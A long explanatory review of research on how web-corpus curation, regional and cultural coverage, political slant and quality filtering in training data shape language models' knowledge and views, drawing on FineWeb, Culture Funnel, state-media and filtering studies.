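Language labels don't show where a page comes from. Al Ghussin and colleagues tried to add this information to all 30.9 billion documents in FineWeb and FineWeb2. Their software first looks for an explicit country code in the page's address, such as "country=ca". It then checks the address against a table of 1.3 million patterns that earlier crawls had linked to countries. If that fails, it looks for other clues, such as a country ending (.fr, for example). It ignores endings such as .ai and .tv, which sites often use for reasons unrelated to the country.

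The software found a region for 26% of the documents. Many of the rest probably have generic addresses, since Common Crawl reports that about 55% of the addresses in a 2025 crawl had endings such as .com. Al Ghussin and colleagues also compared samples of their labels with the server's location and the country named in the page's settings. Even for the most confident labels, all three matched for only 9% of pages and all three differed for 14%. These mismatches aren't necessarily errors, since an Egyptian cook, for example, can put recipes on a French server.

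To study culture, the researchers took up to 10,000 documents from each of the 5,954 combinations of language and region and grouped them by topic. Software then related each topic to 14 cultural categories, such as knowledge, norms and dialects. The amount of text varied more than a hundredfold between world regions, but each of the 14 categories had at least 50 documents in each of the 19 regions.

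The second result shows that every region has some text, but it is poor evidence about what that text covers. The method spreads each topic across all 14 categories, so a region with enough documents will pass the test in every category almost automatically. Chichewa from Malawi failed in all 14, but it had only 546 documents, an average of 39 per category. The software's final labels also matched human judgment for only 22% of the 85 topics on which two annotators reached a consensus.

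Much of the apparent regional coverage is in English. The Caribbean has 66.5 million documents in English and 3.6 million in its other main languages, although most people there speak Spanish or Haitian Creole. An earlier analysis, which used about a fiftieth as much English text, found no coverage of the Caribbean in any category. Some of the English pages counted since then may be for tourists or come from foreign companies that bought a Caribbean web address.

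Even a page in the local language may not represent the people who speak it. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) found that 17.8% of the Uyghur pages in FineWeb2 came from state media, more than half of them from government-controlled outlets. For Khmer, the share was 6.8%, mostly from government-controlled outlets. Keeping more pages in either language would add government news as well as writing by ordinary speakers.

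Regions can also be underrepresented within a language. Spain has fewer than a tenth of the world's Spanish speakers, but FineWeb2 labels all 441 million of its Spanish documents the same way. A corpus with plenty of Spanish could draw too much of it from Spain, and a model trained on it might learn how to renew a Spanish identity card but not a Colombian one.

Al Ghussin and colleagues measured how much the mix of cultural categories differed between countries that share a language, on a scale from 0 (the same mix) to 1 (no overlap). Egypt and Morocco differed by 0.079, India and the United States by 0.071 in English, and the example pair of Spanish-speaking countries by 0.035. When they randomly split documents from one country and compared the parts, 95% of the differences were below 0.002. The differences between countries are therefore unlikely to be chance, but they are small on this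 scale. The uncertain topic labels may hide larger ones.

### Scarce text and absent text

When a language has plenty of text but makes up a small share of a corpus, curators can correct much of the shortage themselves. FineWeb2 has 60 billion words of Indonesian, 40 billion of Persian and 33 billion of Arabic. A developer can use more of this text in training, or ask native speakers to adjust the filters. If useful pages exist but are missing from the corpus, curators may only need to add their addresses to a crawl or correct their language labels.

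Neither approach works when the text doesn't exist. Repeating the 546 Malawian documents in Chichewa a hundred times would add no new text, and for many small languages it would mostly mean repeating the Bible. Somebody has to write or record new material, and the speakers have to agree to share it. The Inuit hunter might teach a grandchild about spring ice but not want a company to have the recording.

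## Do gaps in the data reach the finished model?

A chatbot may give good advice about sea ice even if a filter deleted the Newfoundland fisherman's page, because other pages may contain the same facts. It may also give poor advice even if the page was in its pretraining corpus, because post-training can also affect its answers, and the data developers use for post-training has its own gaps.

### Cultural content in post-training data

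In *The Culture Funnel*, a study from the AI company Cohere, Sahu, Mofakhami and colleagues (2026) measured how much cultural content appears at each stage of training. They had a language model label 5.6 million items from ten public datasets. An item counted as cultural if it dealt with a culture's facts and traditions, its values, how people behave in particular situations, or stereotypes. A looser category covered translation requests and passing details such as currencies. Under these rules, a sum about the cost of a wedding in rupees counted, but "Tell me about Mount Everest" did not.

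| Dataset | What it contains | Share with cultural content |
|---|---|---|
| CulturaX | Web text for pretraining | 65% |
| Dolci Instruct | Instructions | 12% |
| UltraFeedback | Preferences between answers | 18% |
| OpenThoughts | Reasoning problems | 0.8% |
| ShareLM | People's own conversations with AI models | 24% |
| PRISM | Preferences, from a multilingual community | 50% |
| Aya | Instructions, from a multilingual community | 68% |

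The paper describes a consistent decline in the cultural share of the data through the stages of training, but its figures rise from 12% for instructions to 18% for preferences. The reason seems to be mathematics, which makes up 42% of the instruction items and only 4% of the preference items. In seven of the eleven subject areas, the preference data has a smaller cultural share than the instruction data.

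The mix of subjects explains less of the much larger drop after pretraining. If the instruction data had the same subject mix as the pretraining sample, but kept its own cultural share within each subject, about 26% of it would be cultural. Some of the remaining gap may come from the method. The labelling model read whole documents from the pretraining corpus but only the prompts from the post-training datasets, and a long web page is much more likely to mention a holiday than a one-line request is.

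The 65% isn't the share in a real corpus either, because Sahu and colleagues took 100,000 documents in English and 10,000 in each other language, which made English only about 12% of the sample. The labels are also uncertain. Three people labelled some of the items in each of seven language groups, and their agreement on culture ranged from 0.24 to 0.57, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The model's agreement with their majority label ranged from 0.11 to 0.61. The figure for reasoning problems is easier to trust, because 89% of them are mathematics.

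Users' conversations are a fairer comparison because the model labelled only what users wrote. Cultural content was about twice as common in them as in the instruction dataset. The real difference may be larger, because the researchers left out parts of the instruction dataset that deal with code and software tools.

PRISM and Aya show that post-training data can contain plenty of cultural content when people from many places write the prompts. But both datasets are small. The researchers labelled 134,000 items from Aya and 8,000 from PRISM, compared with 1.5 million from Dolci Instruct.

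Sahu and colleagues then tried two ways of using the labels in training. They translated 50,000 English prompts into 66 other languages and labelled the results. In one experiment, they further trained a finished multilingual assistant on only the cultural items, about 15% of the total. In the other, they trained a pretrained model on all the items with the labels attached, and compared it with a copy trained on the same items without labels. The table shows the percentage-point change in each benchmark score.

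| Benchmark | What it tests | Cultural items only | All items, with labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| NormAd | Whether behaviour is acceptable in a given country | +0.2 | +8.0 |
| BLEnD | Knowledge of different cultures | −0.8 | −1.0 |
| BBQ | Avoiding stereotypes | 0.0 | +6.0 |
| MGSM | Mathematics in several languages | −5.0 | 0.0 |
| Global MMLU | Academic knowledge in several languages | −1.6 | +2.3 |

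Selecting cultural items barely helped and made the assistant worse at mathematics. Labelling worked better on two of the three cultural tests. It added no text, so it seems to have helped the model make better use of the text it already had. The model did not gain knowledge of other cultures, which is unsurprising because all the prompts were originally in English.

The labels also included each item's subject, task and location, so the cultural label may not explain all of the improvement. The researchers' instructions to the labelling model contained examples from NormAd and BBQ, the two cultural benchmarks on which scores improved, so the labels may suit those tests unusually well.

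Neither experiment tested whether a shortage of cultural content in post-training data makes a model forget what it learned in pretraining. Sahu and colleagues say the extent of such forgetting is unknown.

### Changing the text and retraining

The best evidence that training text causes a model's views comes from studies that change the text and train again. In *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, Feng, Park and colleagues (2023) continued pretraining two older models, RoBERTa and GPT-2, on six collections of text from news sites and Reddit, each left-leaning, centrist or right-leaning. They first removed text that a classifier rated as hateful, to avoid creating hateful models.

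The researchers measured the models' politics with the political compass, a questionnaire of 62 statements that gives a social score and an economic score, each from −10 to 10. RoBERTa can't hold a conversation, so they had it fill in the blank in "I ___ with this statement" and compared the probabilities it assigned to words such as "agree" and "oppose".

The models generally shifted toward the political leaning of the partisan text they were trained on. The largest reported shift came from left-leaning Reddit posts, which moved RoBERTa's social score from 2.97 (conservative) to −3.03 (liberal). Most shifts were much smaller. Reddit text changed RoBERTa's social score by 1.60 on average, and news changed it by 0.64. Training on more partisan text, or for longer, did not push the model to the extremes.

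The slant also affected other tasks. Feng and colleagues turned versions of RoBERTa into hate-speech detectors. The version trained on left-leaning Reddit posts scored 90.0 on hate speech against LGBTQ+ people and 85.1 on hate speech against white people. The version trained on right-leaning posts scored 88.4 and 86.9. The differences are small, but they suggest that a harm filter built on a slanted model could pass some of the slant on to the next corpus.

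RoBERTa and GPT-2 had no post-training as assistants. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, ran a similar experiment that included this step. They continued the pretraining of Llama 2, a Meta model that had seen relatively little Chinese, on three sets of Chinese documents:

- news articles that the Chinese government had scripted
- other articles from state-controlled media, matched to the scripted ones by topic and date
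- random Chinese web pages from CulturaX

Each version then went through standard post-training in English. The researchers asked it questions in Chinese about China's leaders and institutions and compared its answers with the original model's. After training on only 6,400 scripted articles, the new model gave the answer more favourable to the government almost 80% of the time. The other two sets also made answers more favourable, but by less. When asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model and the one trained on random pages answered yes. The model trained on unscripted state media answered that China is a hybrid, and the one trained on scripted articles answered no and cited the "people's democracy".

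So a slant in pretraining text can survive at least one kind of post-training. The matched articles make the result more convincing because they covered similar events without the script. But Llama 2 had been trained on little other Chinese text, and a model already trained on billions of Chinese pages might be less affected by the new articles.

Waight and colleagues also looked for this kind of text in CulturaX. About 3.1 million documents, 1.64% of its Chinese section, shared long passages with scripted articles or with articles from a state-backed news app. That is about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders and institutions, the share that matched ranged from 3% to 24%. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so a curator who blocked those sites would miss most of the copies.

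The number of documents may be a poor guide to their influence. *Assert, don't describe* (2026) compared different ways of writing about the same scenarios in training text on animal welfare, and moralised versions shifted a model more than concrete, sensory descriptions did. The paper covers only that subject, but if the result holds elsewhere, the fisherman's plain account of what happened one spring might affect a model less than a page that tells readers what to believe.

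Both retraining experiments added slanted text, whereas filters remove text. Welbl and colleagues did test removal, by filtering out toxic text, and the models trained on the filtered text were worse at predicting tweets in African American English. But those models had no post-training, so the experiment doesn't show what an assistant would have said.

### How post-training amplifies or reverses a slant

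Post-training can turn a mild preference into a nearly uniform one. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, set out the mathematics for training that rewards preferred answers. Suppose a model can answer a question from viewpoint A or viewpoint B, and that answers from A always earn a reward higher by Δ. The ideal result of the training is:

odds of A after training = odds of A before training × e^(βΔ)

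A larger β lets the model move further from its pretrained version. If half of the pretrained model's answers take view A and βΔ is 3, training raises the odds of view A from 1 to about 20, so 95% of the answers take it. If only 10% take view A before training, the same training raises the share to 69%, making it the majority view. But if none do, the odds are zero, and no reward can raise them. Real models give almost any answer some tiny probability, so a view that is very rare in the corpus is hard to bring out but not always impossible.

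In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) looked for the stage of post-training that sets a model's views. They trained Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models on two instruction datasets and tested them with 550 questions on 11 topics. Training on WildChat, a set of real conversations with a chatbot, raised the smaller Llama model's probability of answering neutrally about immigration by 0.38, mostly in the first tenth of training. Training on Alpaca, a machine-written dataset, instead raised the probability of a pro-immigration answer by 0.15. The researchers suspect that WildChat produces neutral models because its answers came from GPT-3.5, which tended to avoid taking sides.

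Later training on preferences usually changed these views less, because the preferred and rejected answers in a standard dataset expressed nearly the same values. Bhatia and colleagues call the changes minimal, which seems too strong, since one method raised the probability of supportive answers on climate change by 0.27. Preference training reshaped the models' views when the researchers built pairs of answers with clearly different values. They did not vary the pretraining text, so their results don't show how much of a model's starting position comes from that text.

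Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, measured amplification directly. They took survey questions on which the majorities of two American groups disagree, such as 200 that divide Democrats from Republicans, and built 11 training sets in which one group's share of the answers ranged from 0% to 100% in steps of 10%. In general, on questions covered in training, the finished models were more one-sided than their training data. For example, a model trained on 70% Democratic answers would side with Democrats on more than 70% of those questions. On new questions, the models leaned the same way but less strongly. Having a model reason before it answered reduced the amplification.

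Balanced data did not always undo a model's preference. It did when the second round of training used example answers. A common method that trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers left the preference nearly unchanged unless most of the new data favored the opposite side. With some sequences of methods, no mixture of data could restore the balance.

Slants can also spread through text that contains no opinions. Liu and colleagues used deliberately slanted models to answer 5,000 questions from each of three ordinary collections, including school mathematics problems, then trained smaller models on the answers. The smaller models picked up some of the original models' slant in every combination tested. A curator who used a slanted model to write synthetic text could therefore check every page for opinions and still pass on the model's slant. The experiment used answers written for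 post-training, so it's unclear whether rewritten web pages, like the ones Nvidia makes for pretraining, would have the same effect.

### Comparing answers with surveys and training data

Most research on models' values compares a finished model's answers to survey questions with people's answers. In 2023, Santurkar and colleagues built a set of such questions from Pew Research Center's polls of Americans, and Durmus and colleagues compared model answers with opinion around the world. These and later studies found that models reflect the opinions of some groups and nations more than others. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an earlier test of five GPT models, all of which gave answers close to the values of English-speaking and Protestant European countries.

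Such results are consistent with the claim that narrow training data produces narrow models, but they don't test it. The same answers could come from the pretraining corpus, the people who rated answers in post-training, or instructions the company adds to every conversation.

The wording of survey questions is also a problem. *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that direct questions often draw neutral or cautious answers, so it turns them into scenarios. A question about the importance of religion, for example, becomes a choice between two workplace policies. Human answers to the original survey questions predicted the scenario choices for most of the values tested, so the scenarios seem to measure much the same values. A model's neutral answer to a survey question may therefore hide a preference that appears when it has to choose.

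In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) collected 2,160 answers to each of 239 policy statements to account for the effect of wording. They used six versions of each statement and 12 sets of instructions, and repeated each combination 30 times. Besides surveying the models, they measured the political leaning of samples from the models' own training data.

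| Training data | Stage | Left-leaning documents per right-leaning one |
|---|---|---|
| The Pile | Pretraining | 2.55 |
| RefinedWeb | Pretraining | 2.27 |
| Dolma 3, for Olmo 3 | Pretraining | 1.77 |
| Dolmino 3, for Olmo 3 | Final part of pretraining | 1.66 |
| Olmo 3 instructions | Post-training | 6.28 |
| Olmo 3 preferences | Post-training | 4.46 |

The Pile and RefinedWeb are the least curated of the pretraining sets, so these figures don't suggest that stricter curation favours the left, though the sets also came from different sources. The figures also don't show that right-leaning writing is missing, because nobody has measured the ratio on the web as a whole. The software missed left-leaning articles more often than right-leaning ones, so the true ratios may be higher.

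On eight policy issues, the positions in the training data correlated with the models' positions at 0.88 on average. The match was already strong in the pretrained version of Olmo 3, which suggests that its leaning did not begin in post-training. Ceron and colleagues say that this doesn't establish a cause, and eight issues is a small sample. The pretraining sets also correlated with one another at 0.96 on average, so a model's answers would probably match another model's training data almost as well as its own.

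*One Model, Many Morals* (2025) looked for the sources of individual answers by matching phrases in Olmo 2's moral reasoning to its training text. Most matches came from pretraining, though answers in languages other than English matched text from later stages more often. A match shows that a phrase also appears in a training document, but the model might have given the same answer without training on it.

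### Speaking a language and sharing its speakers' values

Sahu and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale that found no correlation between how good models are at a language and how well they reflect its culture. A correlation might be expected if missing text explained cultural gaps. One possible reason for its absence is that, when Sahu and colleagues added languages to a dataset, it covered more places but the overall share of cultural content stopped rising.

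A model's answers can still differ between languages. *Mapping Geopolitical Bias in 11 Large Language Models* (2025) found that asking in Mandarin instead of English always made the models' answers more favourable to China, wherever the company that built the model was based. Waight and colleagues compared 37 countries that are each home to at least 70% of the speakers of a language. They found that models described a country's government more favourably in its own language where the media were less free. They repeated the comparison with the newest models available at the time of publication.

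The two findings are compatible, because text in a language may not represent the people who speak it. A model that learned about Chinese politics partly from scripted news would answer differently in Chinese, but its answers might move closer to the government's views rather than the public's.

Other causes can produce similar patterns. According to *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Chinese regulations require companies to restrict politically sensitive content, so a Chinese model may withhold facts that were in its training data. *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators* points out that a company's region affects its choice of training data, the languages it supports and its moderation rules, and that outsiders can't easily separate these effects. Models also search the web while answering, and *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*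 found that when they drew on state media aimed at foreign audiences, their answers differed more between languages.

### Missing knowledge, narrow defaults and lost viewpoints

Suppose a model gives everyone who asks about sea ice the same table of safe thicknesses. It may never have learned that a current can weaken thick ice, which a factual question about currents would test. It may have learned this but mention it only when someone asks how local fishermen judge the ice. Or it may give the table even to someone who asks for the fishermen's method. An open question would show the model's default answer, which is mostly what surveys of models' values measure. An explicit request for the fishermen's method would show whether the model can depart from that default.

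Dierking and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4 on questions about everyday decisions in which two opposing cultural values, such as individualism and collectivism, lead to different but reasonable actions. They trained the models to favour one side, then tested them on new questions. Early in training, the models already chose the favoured side almost always when given no instructions. With more training, they also became worse at following an explicit instruction to answer from the other side.

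The models had mostly stopped recognising which answer belonged to the other side. Dierking and colleagues tested whether this could be reversed by briefly training Llama only to match answers to values. On new questions, its success at both recognising and following the requested side rose from near zero to over 90%, while it largely kept its one-sided default. The matching exercises resembled the test instructions, so some of the improvement may come from practice with similar wording. Multiple-choice tests may also overstate the loss of this ability, because some versions that no longer picked the other side's answer from a list could still argue for it in their own words.

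The experiment shows that a model can stop expressing a view without any change to its pretraining corpus, though it doesn't measure how much current models have lost, because no company is likely to train an assistant on such one-sided data alone. So when an assistant can't give the fishermen's view of the ice, a developer should test the pretrained version before blaming a filter. If that version can explain how a current weakens ice, the fault lies in post-training, and a little more training might correct it. But post-training can't bring out the Inuit hunter's spoken lesson if the model was never trained on it in any form.

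## Can filters keep more kinds of text without making models worse?

Strict quality filters raise scores on the tests that developers use, but they discard most of the web. A curator who wants to keep more kinds of text needs to know how much a looser filter would lower those scores. Several teams have trained models to measure this, but they nearly always focused on subjects or languages rather than groups of people.

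### The case for strict filtering

Developers who filter strictly argue that each training run can process only so much text, so spam displaces text that would have taught the model more. Penedo and colleagues trained models with 1.71 billion parameters on 350 billion tokens from different corpora. The FineWeb-Edu model reached 33.6% on MMLU after 38 billion tokens, while the model trained on Matrix, the next-best corpus, needed about 300 billion for a similar score. By the end of training, the FineWeb-Edu model was four points ahead of the FineWeb model on MMLU and 11 points ahead on ARC. Scoring all of FineWeb took 6,000 hours on one high-end chip, which is little compared with a large training run.

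*DataComp-LM* reports that the DCLM team's model, with 7 billion parameters, scored 63.7% on MMLU after training on 2.6 trillion tokens. Meta's Llama 3, with 8 billion parameters, scored 66.2% after training on nearly six times as much text. The filter doesn't explain the whole result, because the team also added collections of code and mathematics. In a closer comparison, models with about 7 billion parameters and 140 billion training tokens averaged 36.9 on DCLM's 22 main tests when trained on RefinedWeb, a corpus filtered by rules, and 41.0 when trained on the tenth of pages that the DCLM classifier scored highest.

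Adding hand-picked sources to a strictly filtered corpus could even make models worse. In a test on smaller models, the team replaced a third of the training text with Wikipedia, books, scientific papers, code and answers from the Stack Exchange forums. The average score rose by 2.2 points for a model trained on C4 but fell by 1.2 points for one trained on DCLM-Baseline.

Some of the gains from filtering could come from leaked test questions. *Gaperon* (2025), which describes a set of French and English models, reports that the DCLM classifier gives very high ranks to pages that resemble benchmark questions. Keeping only the top 5% of pages makes a leaked question on one of those pages about 20 times as common in the training text. In an earlier experiment, the DCLM team removed passages that matched MMLU or HellaSwag questions from its corpus and trained again, and both scores rose slightly.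 Copied questions probably don't explain the results on those two tests, but pages that only resemble test questions would have stayed in the corpus.

Strict filtering can also work in a language with much less text than English. In *Repetition over Diversity*, Aynetdinov, Haller and Akbik (2026) started with 496 million German pages from FineWeb2. They trained classifiers to find coherent, informative and educational pages, and called the pages that met all three standards the "dense core". Each language model they trained had 350 million parameters and processed 100 billion tokens, so a model trained on a small selection processed the same pages several times.

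| Pages used | Share of the pool that qualified | Passes over the text | Average of six tests | LAMBADA (last word of a story passage) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample | all | 1 | 34.4 | 33.5 |
| Coherent | 61% | 1 | 36.5 | 38.3 |
| Informative | 9% | 1.5 | 38.0 | 38.5 |
| Educational | 6% | 3 | 38.6 | 36.5 |
| Dense core | 5% | 3.6 | 39.2 | 37.6 |

The core beat the random sample by 4.9 points, and by 5.1 points when the researchers repeated the comparison with billion-parameter models. Earlier research had found diminishing returns after about four passes over the same text, but these models were still improving after 7.2 passes. The advantage remained after the models were trained as assistants. Three judge models marked 24% of the larger core model's answers as correct, compared with 18% for the larger model trained on random pages.

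The same results give some support to a lighter filter. Selecting for coherence alone kept 61% of the pages and brought 2.1 of the 4.9 points, apparently by removing fragments and jumbled text. It also beat the dense core on LAMBADA. Another team's strict German selection, AA High, scored only 33.1, below the random sample. Aynetdinov and colleagues blame the weaker models that graded its pages.

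### What strict filters lose

*An Empirical Exploration in Quality Filtering of Text Data* (Gao, 2021) found that filtering too strictly can make models worse. Gao used a classifier like GPT-3's, with OpenAI's random sampling rule, at six levels of strictness that discarded between 41% and 93% of the pages. Every training set was 40 gigabytes, so stricter filtering didn't reduce the amount of training text. As the filter became stricter, the average score of 1.3-billion-parameter models on 13 tests rose at first and then fell.

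Gao also measured which kinds of text the filter removed. The share of pages resembling books stayed about level until the filter discarded roughly 60% of pages, then dropped sharply. Pages resembling medical abstracts began to disappear earlier. Gao attributes this to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people optimize heavily for it. The classifier favored pages similar to those Reddit users had linked to. A lenient cutoff removed junk, but a stricter one also removed good text of other kinds.

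On several of Gao's tests, the models scored no better than guessing, and on the others, the point where stricter filtering stopped helping varied. That point also depends on the classifier. Models trained on pages chosen by the newer DCLM classifier did better on DCLM's 22 main tests when the team kept a tenth of the pages than when it kept a fifth.

In *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2026) examined why such classifiers work. They filtered a large web corpus using five reference corpora and trained models with 350 million parameters, always with enough text to avoid repetition. Accuracy on ARC-Easy, a set of simpler school science questions, generally kept rising as the filters became stricter. But with most of the reference corpora, strict filtering eventually made models worse at predicting the reference text itself.

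This happens because the classifier compares two probabilities. If r is how likely a page is in the reference corpus and w is how likely it is on the ordinary web, an ideal classifier gives the page this score:

score = r / (r + w)

A page that is equally likely in the reference corpus and the ordinary web scores 0.5, even if pages like it make up much of the reference corpus. Pages that are rare in the reference corpus still score 0.9 if they are nine times as likely there as on the ordinary web. A strict cutoff therefore favours pages unlike the ordinary web and doesn't reproduce the reference corpus's mix of text.

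In another experiment, the researchers used a filter to build a reference corpus large enough to train on directly. A model trained on this corpus scored 50.1%, while a model trained on pages chosen by a second classifier, which was trained on the same corpus, scored 53.8%. Nait Saada and colleagues conclude that filters help mainly by removing bad text at scale, rather than by selecting a small set of the best text. Their results only partly support this, because the second classifier kept just the top 1% of pages. The experiments give stronger evidence that filtered text differs from its reference corpus than that a loose cutoff works as well as a strict one.

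They also tested whether training on high-quality text makes a model better at predicting all kinds of text, including low-quality text. When they made low-quality text by scrambling documents, models trained on mostly intact text often predicted scrambled text better than models trained on scrambled text did. But when they used the classifier's scores to measure quality, training on high-scoring pages didn't reliably prepare a model for low-scoring ones. People whose writing gets low scores therefore may not benefit from a filter that removes it.

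Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling*, compared the DCLM classifier with a method that selects for variety. Software turns each page into a list of numbers representing its content, and finds the main themes in the pages chosen so far. Leaving out a small constant that prevents division by zero, a page's leverage score is the sum, over all themes, of:

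the theme's share of the page ÷ the theme's share of the pages already chosen

Suppose product reviews make up 75% of the chosen text and sea ice makes up 1%. A page entirely about sea ice scores 1 ÷ 0.01 = 100, while another product review scores 1 ÷ 0.75, or about 1.3. The method would pick the Newfoundland fisherman's page because its subject is rare, without comparing it to a reference corpus.

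The researchers used each method to select 40% of a cleaned set of web pages and trained models with 1.1 billion parameters on 60 billion tokens. They measured code ability in bits per byte, which is lower when a model predicts code better. The last column comes from searching each method's selection for pages containing code.

| Selection method | Average of seven language tests | Code, bits per byte | Code pages found |
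|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 47.7% | 2.73 | 1,003 |
| DCLM classifier | 50.2% | 2.67 | 1,544 |
| Leverage scores | 48.9% | 2.56 | 1,879 |

Ma and colleagues overstate the effect of the DCLM classifier when they describe this as a collapse in diversity that deprives the model of code. The classifier kept about 50% more code pages than random selection did. Its selection was also more varied than a random one by the Vendi score, one of the paper's measures of variety (179 compared with 168), though less varied than the leverage selection (204). Their description fits two of the other filters better, including the one from Dolma 3, because those filters kept fewer code pages than random selection.

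Adding separate code to make up 30% of the training text shrank the gap between the two methods to between 1% and 3%. Developers can therefore use large collections of code to replace most of what a web filter loses in code, but they have no similar collection of advice from Newfoundland fishermen.

### Why the results differ

The German team gave every model the same amount of training, while *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* compares the best result each corpus can produce with unlimited training. The paper's strictest filter left only about 14 million of the pool's 670 million tokens, so models trained on that text soon ran out of new material, but models trained on the full pool still had more to learn from.

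With larger pools, unfiltered text needed more training to outperform filtered text. A billion-parameter model trained on unfiltered text overtook one trained on text filtered by RefinedWeb's rules after about one pass over the 670-million-token pool, but needed about ten passes over a pool of 10 billion tokens. The researchers project that with a pool of 240 trillion tokens, unfiltered text would outperform filtered text at around 10³⁰ calculations. That is about 2,000 times the figure they give for the largest training runs, so for now a developer with a limited budget has good reason to filter.

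Irrelevant material is more likely to harm small models because they have less room for it. When the researchers added documents whose words were in random order, a model with 15 million parameters got worse, but one with 330 million eventually predicted ordinary text better, even when the pool contained twice as many scrambled documents as real ones. Since a large model can learn something from scrambled text, a badly spelled page about ice is unlikely to harm it. The drawback of keeping such pages is mainly the extra training time.

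Whether filtering helps can also depend on how much text is available. Almeida and colleagues found that C4's rules helped a Portuguese model for the first 80 billion tokens of training but hurt it afterwards, when it had used up its 78 billion tokens of filtered text and started to repeat them. The German models kept improving through seven passes over their text. One possible reason is that the German classifiers chose pages for their content, while C4's rules mostly check format. Another is that the Portuguese model had already trained on a trillion English tokens.

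Each study also measured a different kind of variety. The German team compared the number of different pages, Gao looked at resemblance to books and medical abstracts, and Ma and colleagues looked at how widely the pages' content was spread. None counted authors or dialects, so a corpus could gain text about code, medicine and cookery without gaining any writers from rural counties.

A leverage score might not help with dialect either. If software represents the fisherman's advice in much the same way in Newfoundland English and in standard English, both versions will get about the same score. The study did not test how the software handles dialect.

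### What the benchmarks leave out

Most of the tests in these experiments cover school subjects, common sense or code, and hardly any cover dialect, local knowledge or range of opinion. A filter could delete every page about rotten sea ice without lowering a model's ARC score. *DataComp-LM* lists fairness and multilingual ability among the areas its benchmark should add. Aynetdinov and colleagues did not test their models for demographic bias.

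Penedo and colleagues measured how well models trained on FineWeb and FineWeb-Edu predicted text from many sources, a test that gets much less attention than their benchmark scores. The FineWeb-Edu model was generally better on Wikipedia, academic papers and code. The FineWeb model was better on tweets in African American English and on Reddit posts, and also on 4chan and Gab, two sites known for abusive posts.

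The educational filter raised MMLU by four points but made the model worse at predicting tweets in one dialect. A developer who looked only at the benchmark scores would have seen no loss. Worse prediction of tweets doesn't necessarily mean worse help for the people who write them, and neither model was trained as an assistant.

Translating benchmarks into more languages doesn't solve this. *Toward Culturally Grounded Natural Language Processing* (2026), a research review, warns that tests translated from English can carry over assumptions about school curricula and what counts as common knowledge. The German team and *Improving Romanian LLM Pretraining Data using Diversity and Quality Filtering* (2025) both used translated tests. A high score on these tests shows that a model can answer American-style questions in German or Romanian.

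Research on images suggests that a filter can raise models' benchmark scores while reducing their cultural knowledge. *FineVision* (2025), which presents a dataset of images and text, cites a 2024 study that kept only images with English captions. This raised scores on benchmarks centred on Western countries, but models understood other cultures less well and performed worse for poorer groups. The filter selected by language, not quality, so the study is only indirect evidence about the filters discussed here.

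### Technical changes to filters

Lowering the cutoff is the simplest change. When the DCLM team kept 20% of pages instead of 10%, the average score on its 22 main tests fell from 41.0 to 38.7. But on all 53 tests, keeping 15%, or 50% more pages, did as well as keeping 10% (21.5 compared with 21.4). The extra pages are the ones the classifier ranks next best, though, so a lower cutoff does little for writing it ranks near the bottom.

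A developer can also train on varied text first and strictly filtered text later. Aynetdinov and colleagues trained a model on 50 billion tokens of random pages, then 50 billion from the dense core. It scored 37.6, compared with 34.4 for random pages alone and 39.2 for the core alone. The model kept about two-thirds of the gain from strict filtering, although half of its training text was unselected. With twice as much training, the mixed approach came closer to the core's score but never exceeded it.

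Sampling within topics prevents one subject from crowding out another. Olmo 3's developers already do this, and Gohari and colleagues use separate limits for subjects such as science and medicine. Their GneissWeb recipe keeps about 10 trillion of FineWeb's 15 trillion tokens. Among models with 1.4 billion parameters trained on 350 billion tokens, those using GneissWeb scored 2.7 points higher than those using FineWeb on a set of 11 benchmarks, and 1.8 points higher on a set of 20. So a filter can keep two-thirds of the text and still improve a model. The recipe also removes repeated passages and combines several classifiers, so these figures don't show how much the separate limits contributed.

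None of the work described here has trained models to test sampling within regions, but simple arithmetic suggests that it would do little harm to model performance when the groups are small. Suppose a pool has a million pages, including 10,000 from one rural region. A single cutoff keeps 100,000 pages, but only 400 (4%) of the region's. If the curator keeps the region's top 10% instead, 600 more of its pages replace 600 from elsewhere, changing 0.6% of the corpus. Even if all 600 new pages were useless for benchmarks, the scores would probably barely change.

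Ranking pages within each region is difficult in practice because software could identify the region of only about a quarter of the documents in FineWeb and FineWeb2. Such a ranking would still favour each region's most standard English.

Using several reference corpora can widen the range of text a filter accepts, as Nvidia found when it combined three classifiers. But adding more corpora of the same kind may not help much. Nait Saada and colleagues found that classifiers trained on different reference corpora all tended to select text resembling common benchmarks.

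A curator who wants a filter to keep oral history or dialect would probably have to include them among the good examples, and none of these studies did so. The curator would need to choose the examples carefully, because much of the African American Language that researchers found in C4 was advertising, song lyrics or machine-written text.

Curators who work in languages other than English need classifiers trained on those languages. Almeida and colleagues ran the English FineWeb-Edu classifier on 10,000 Portuguese pages graded by GPT-4o, and it got an F1 score of 0.48. If about a tenth of the pages should have passed, rejecting every page would score about 0.47, averaged over passing and failing pages, so the classifier was probably rejecting almost everything. A classifier trained on 110,000 Portuguese pages scored 0.77.

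The training results are less clear. Almeida and colleagues added Portuguese pages on education, science and technology to an existing corpus of 80 billion tokens. The resulting model trailed one trained on the original corpus for much of the run, then finished up to 1.5 points ahead. It also had about 20 billion more tokens of distinct text, which may explain part of the gain.

In the Romanian study, two filters improved a 7-billion-parameter model that had already trained mostly on English, and the filter designed for Romanian did best on all three translated tests. AA High's failure in German shows that a filter built for a specific language still may not work.

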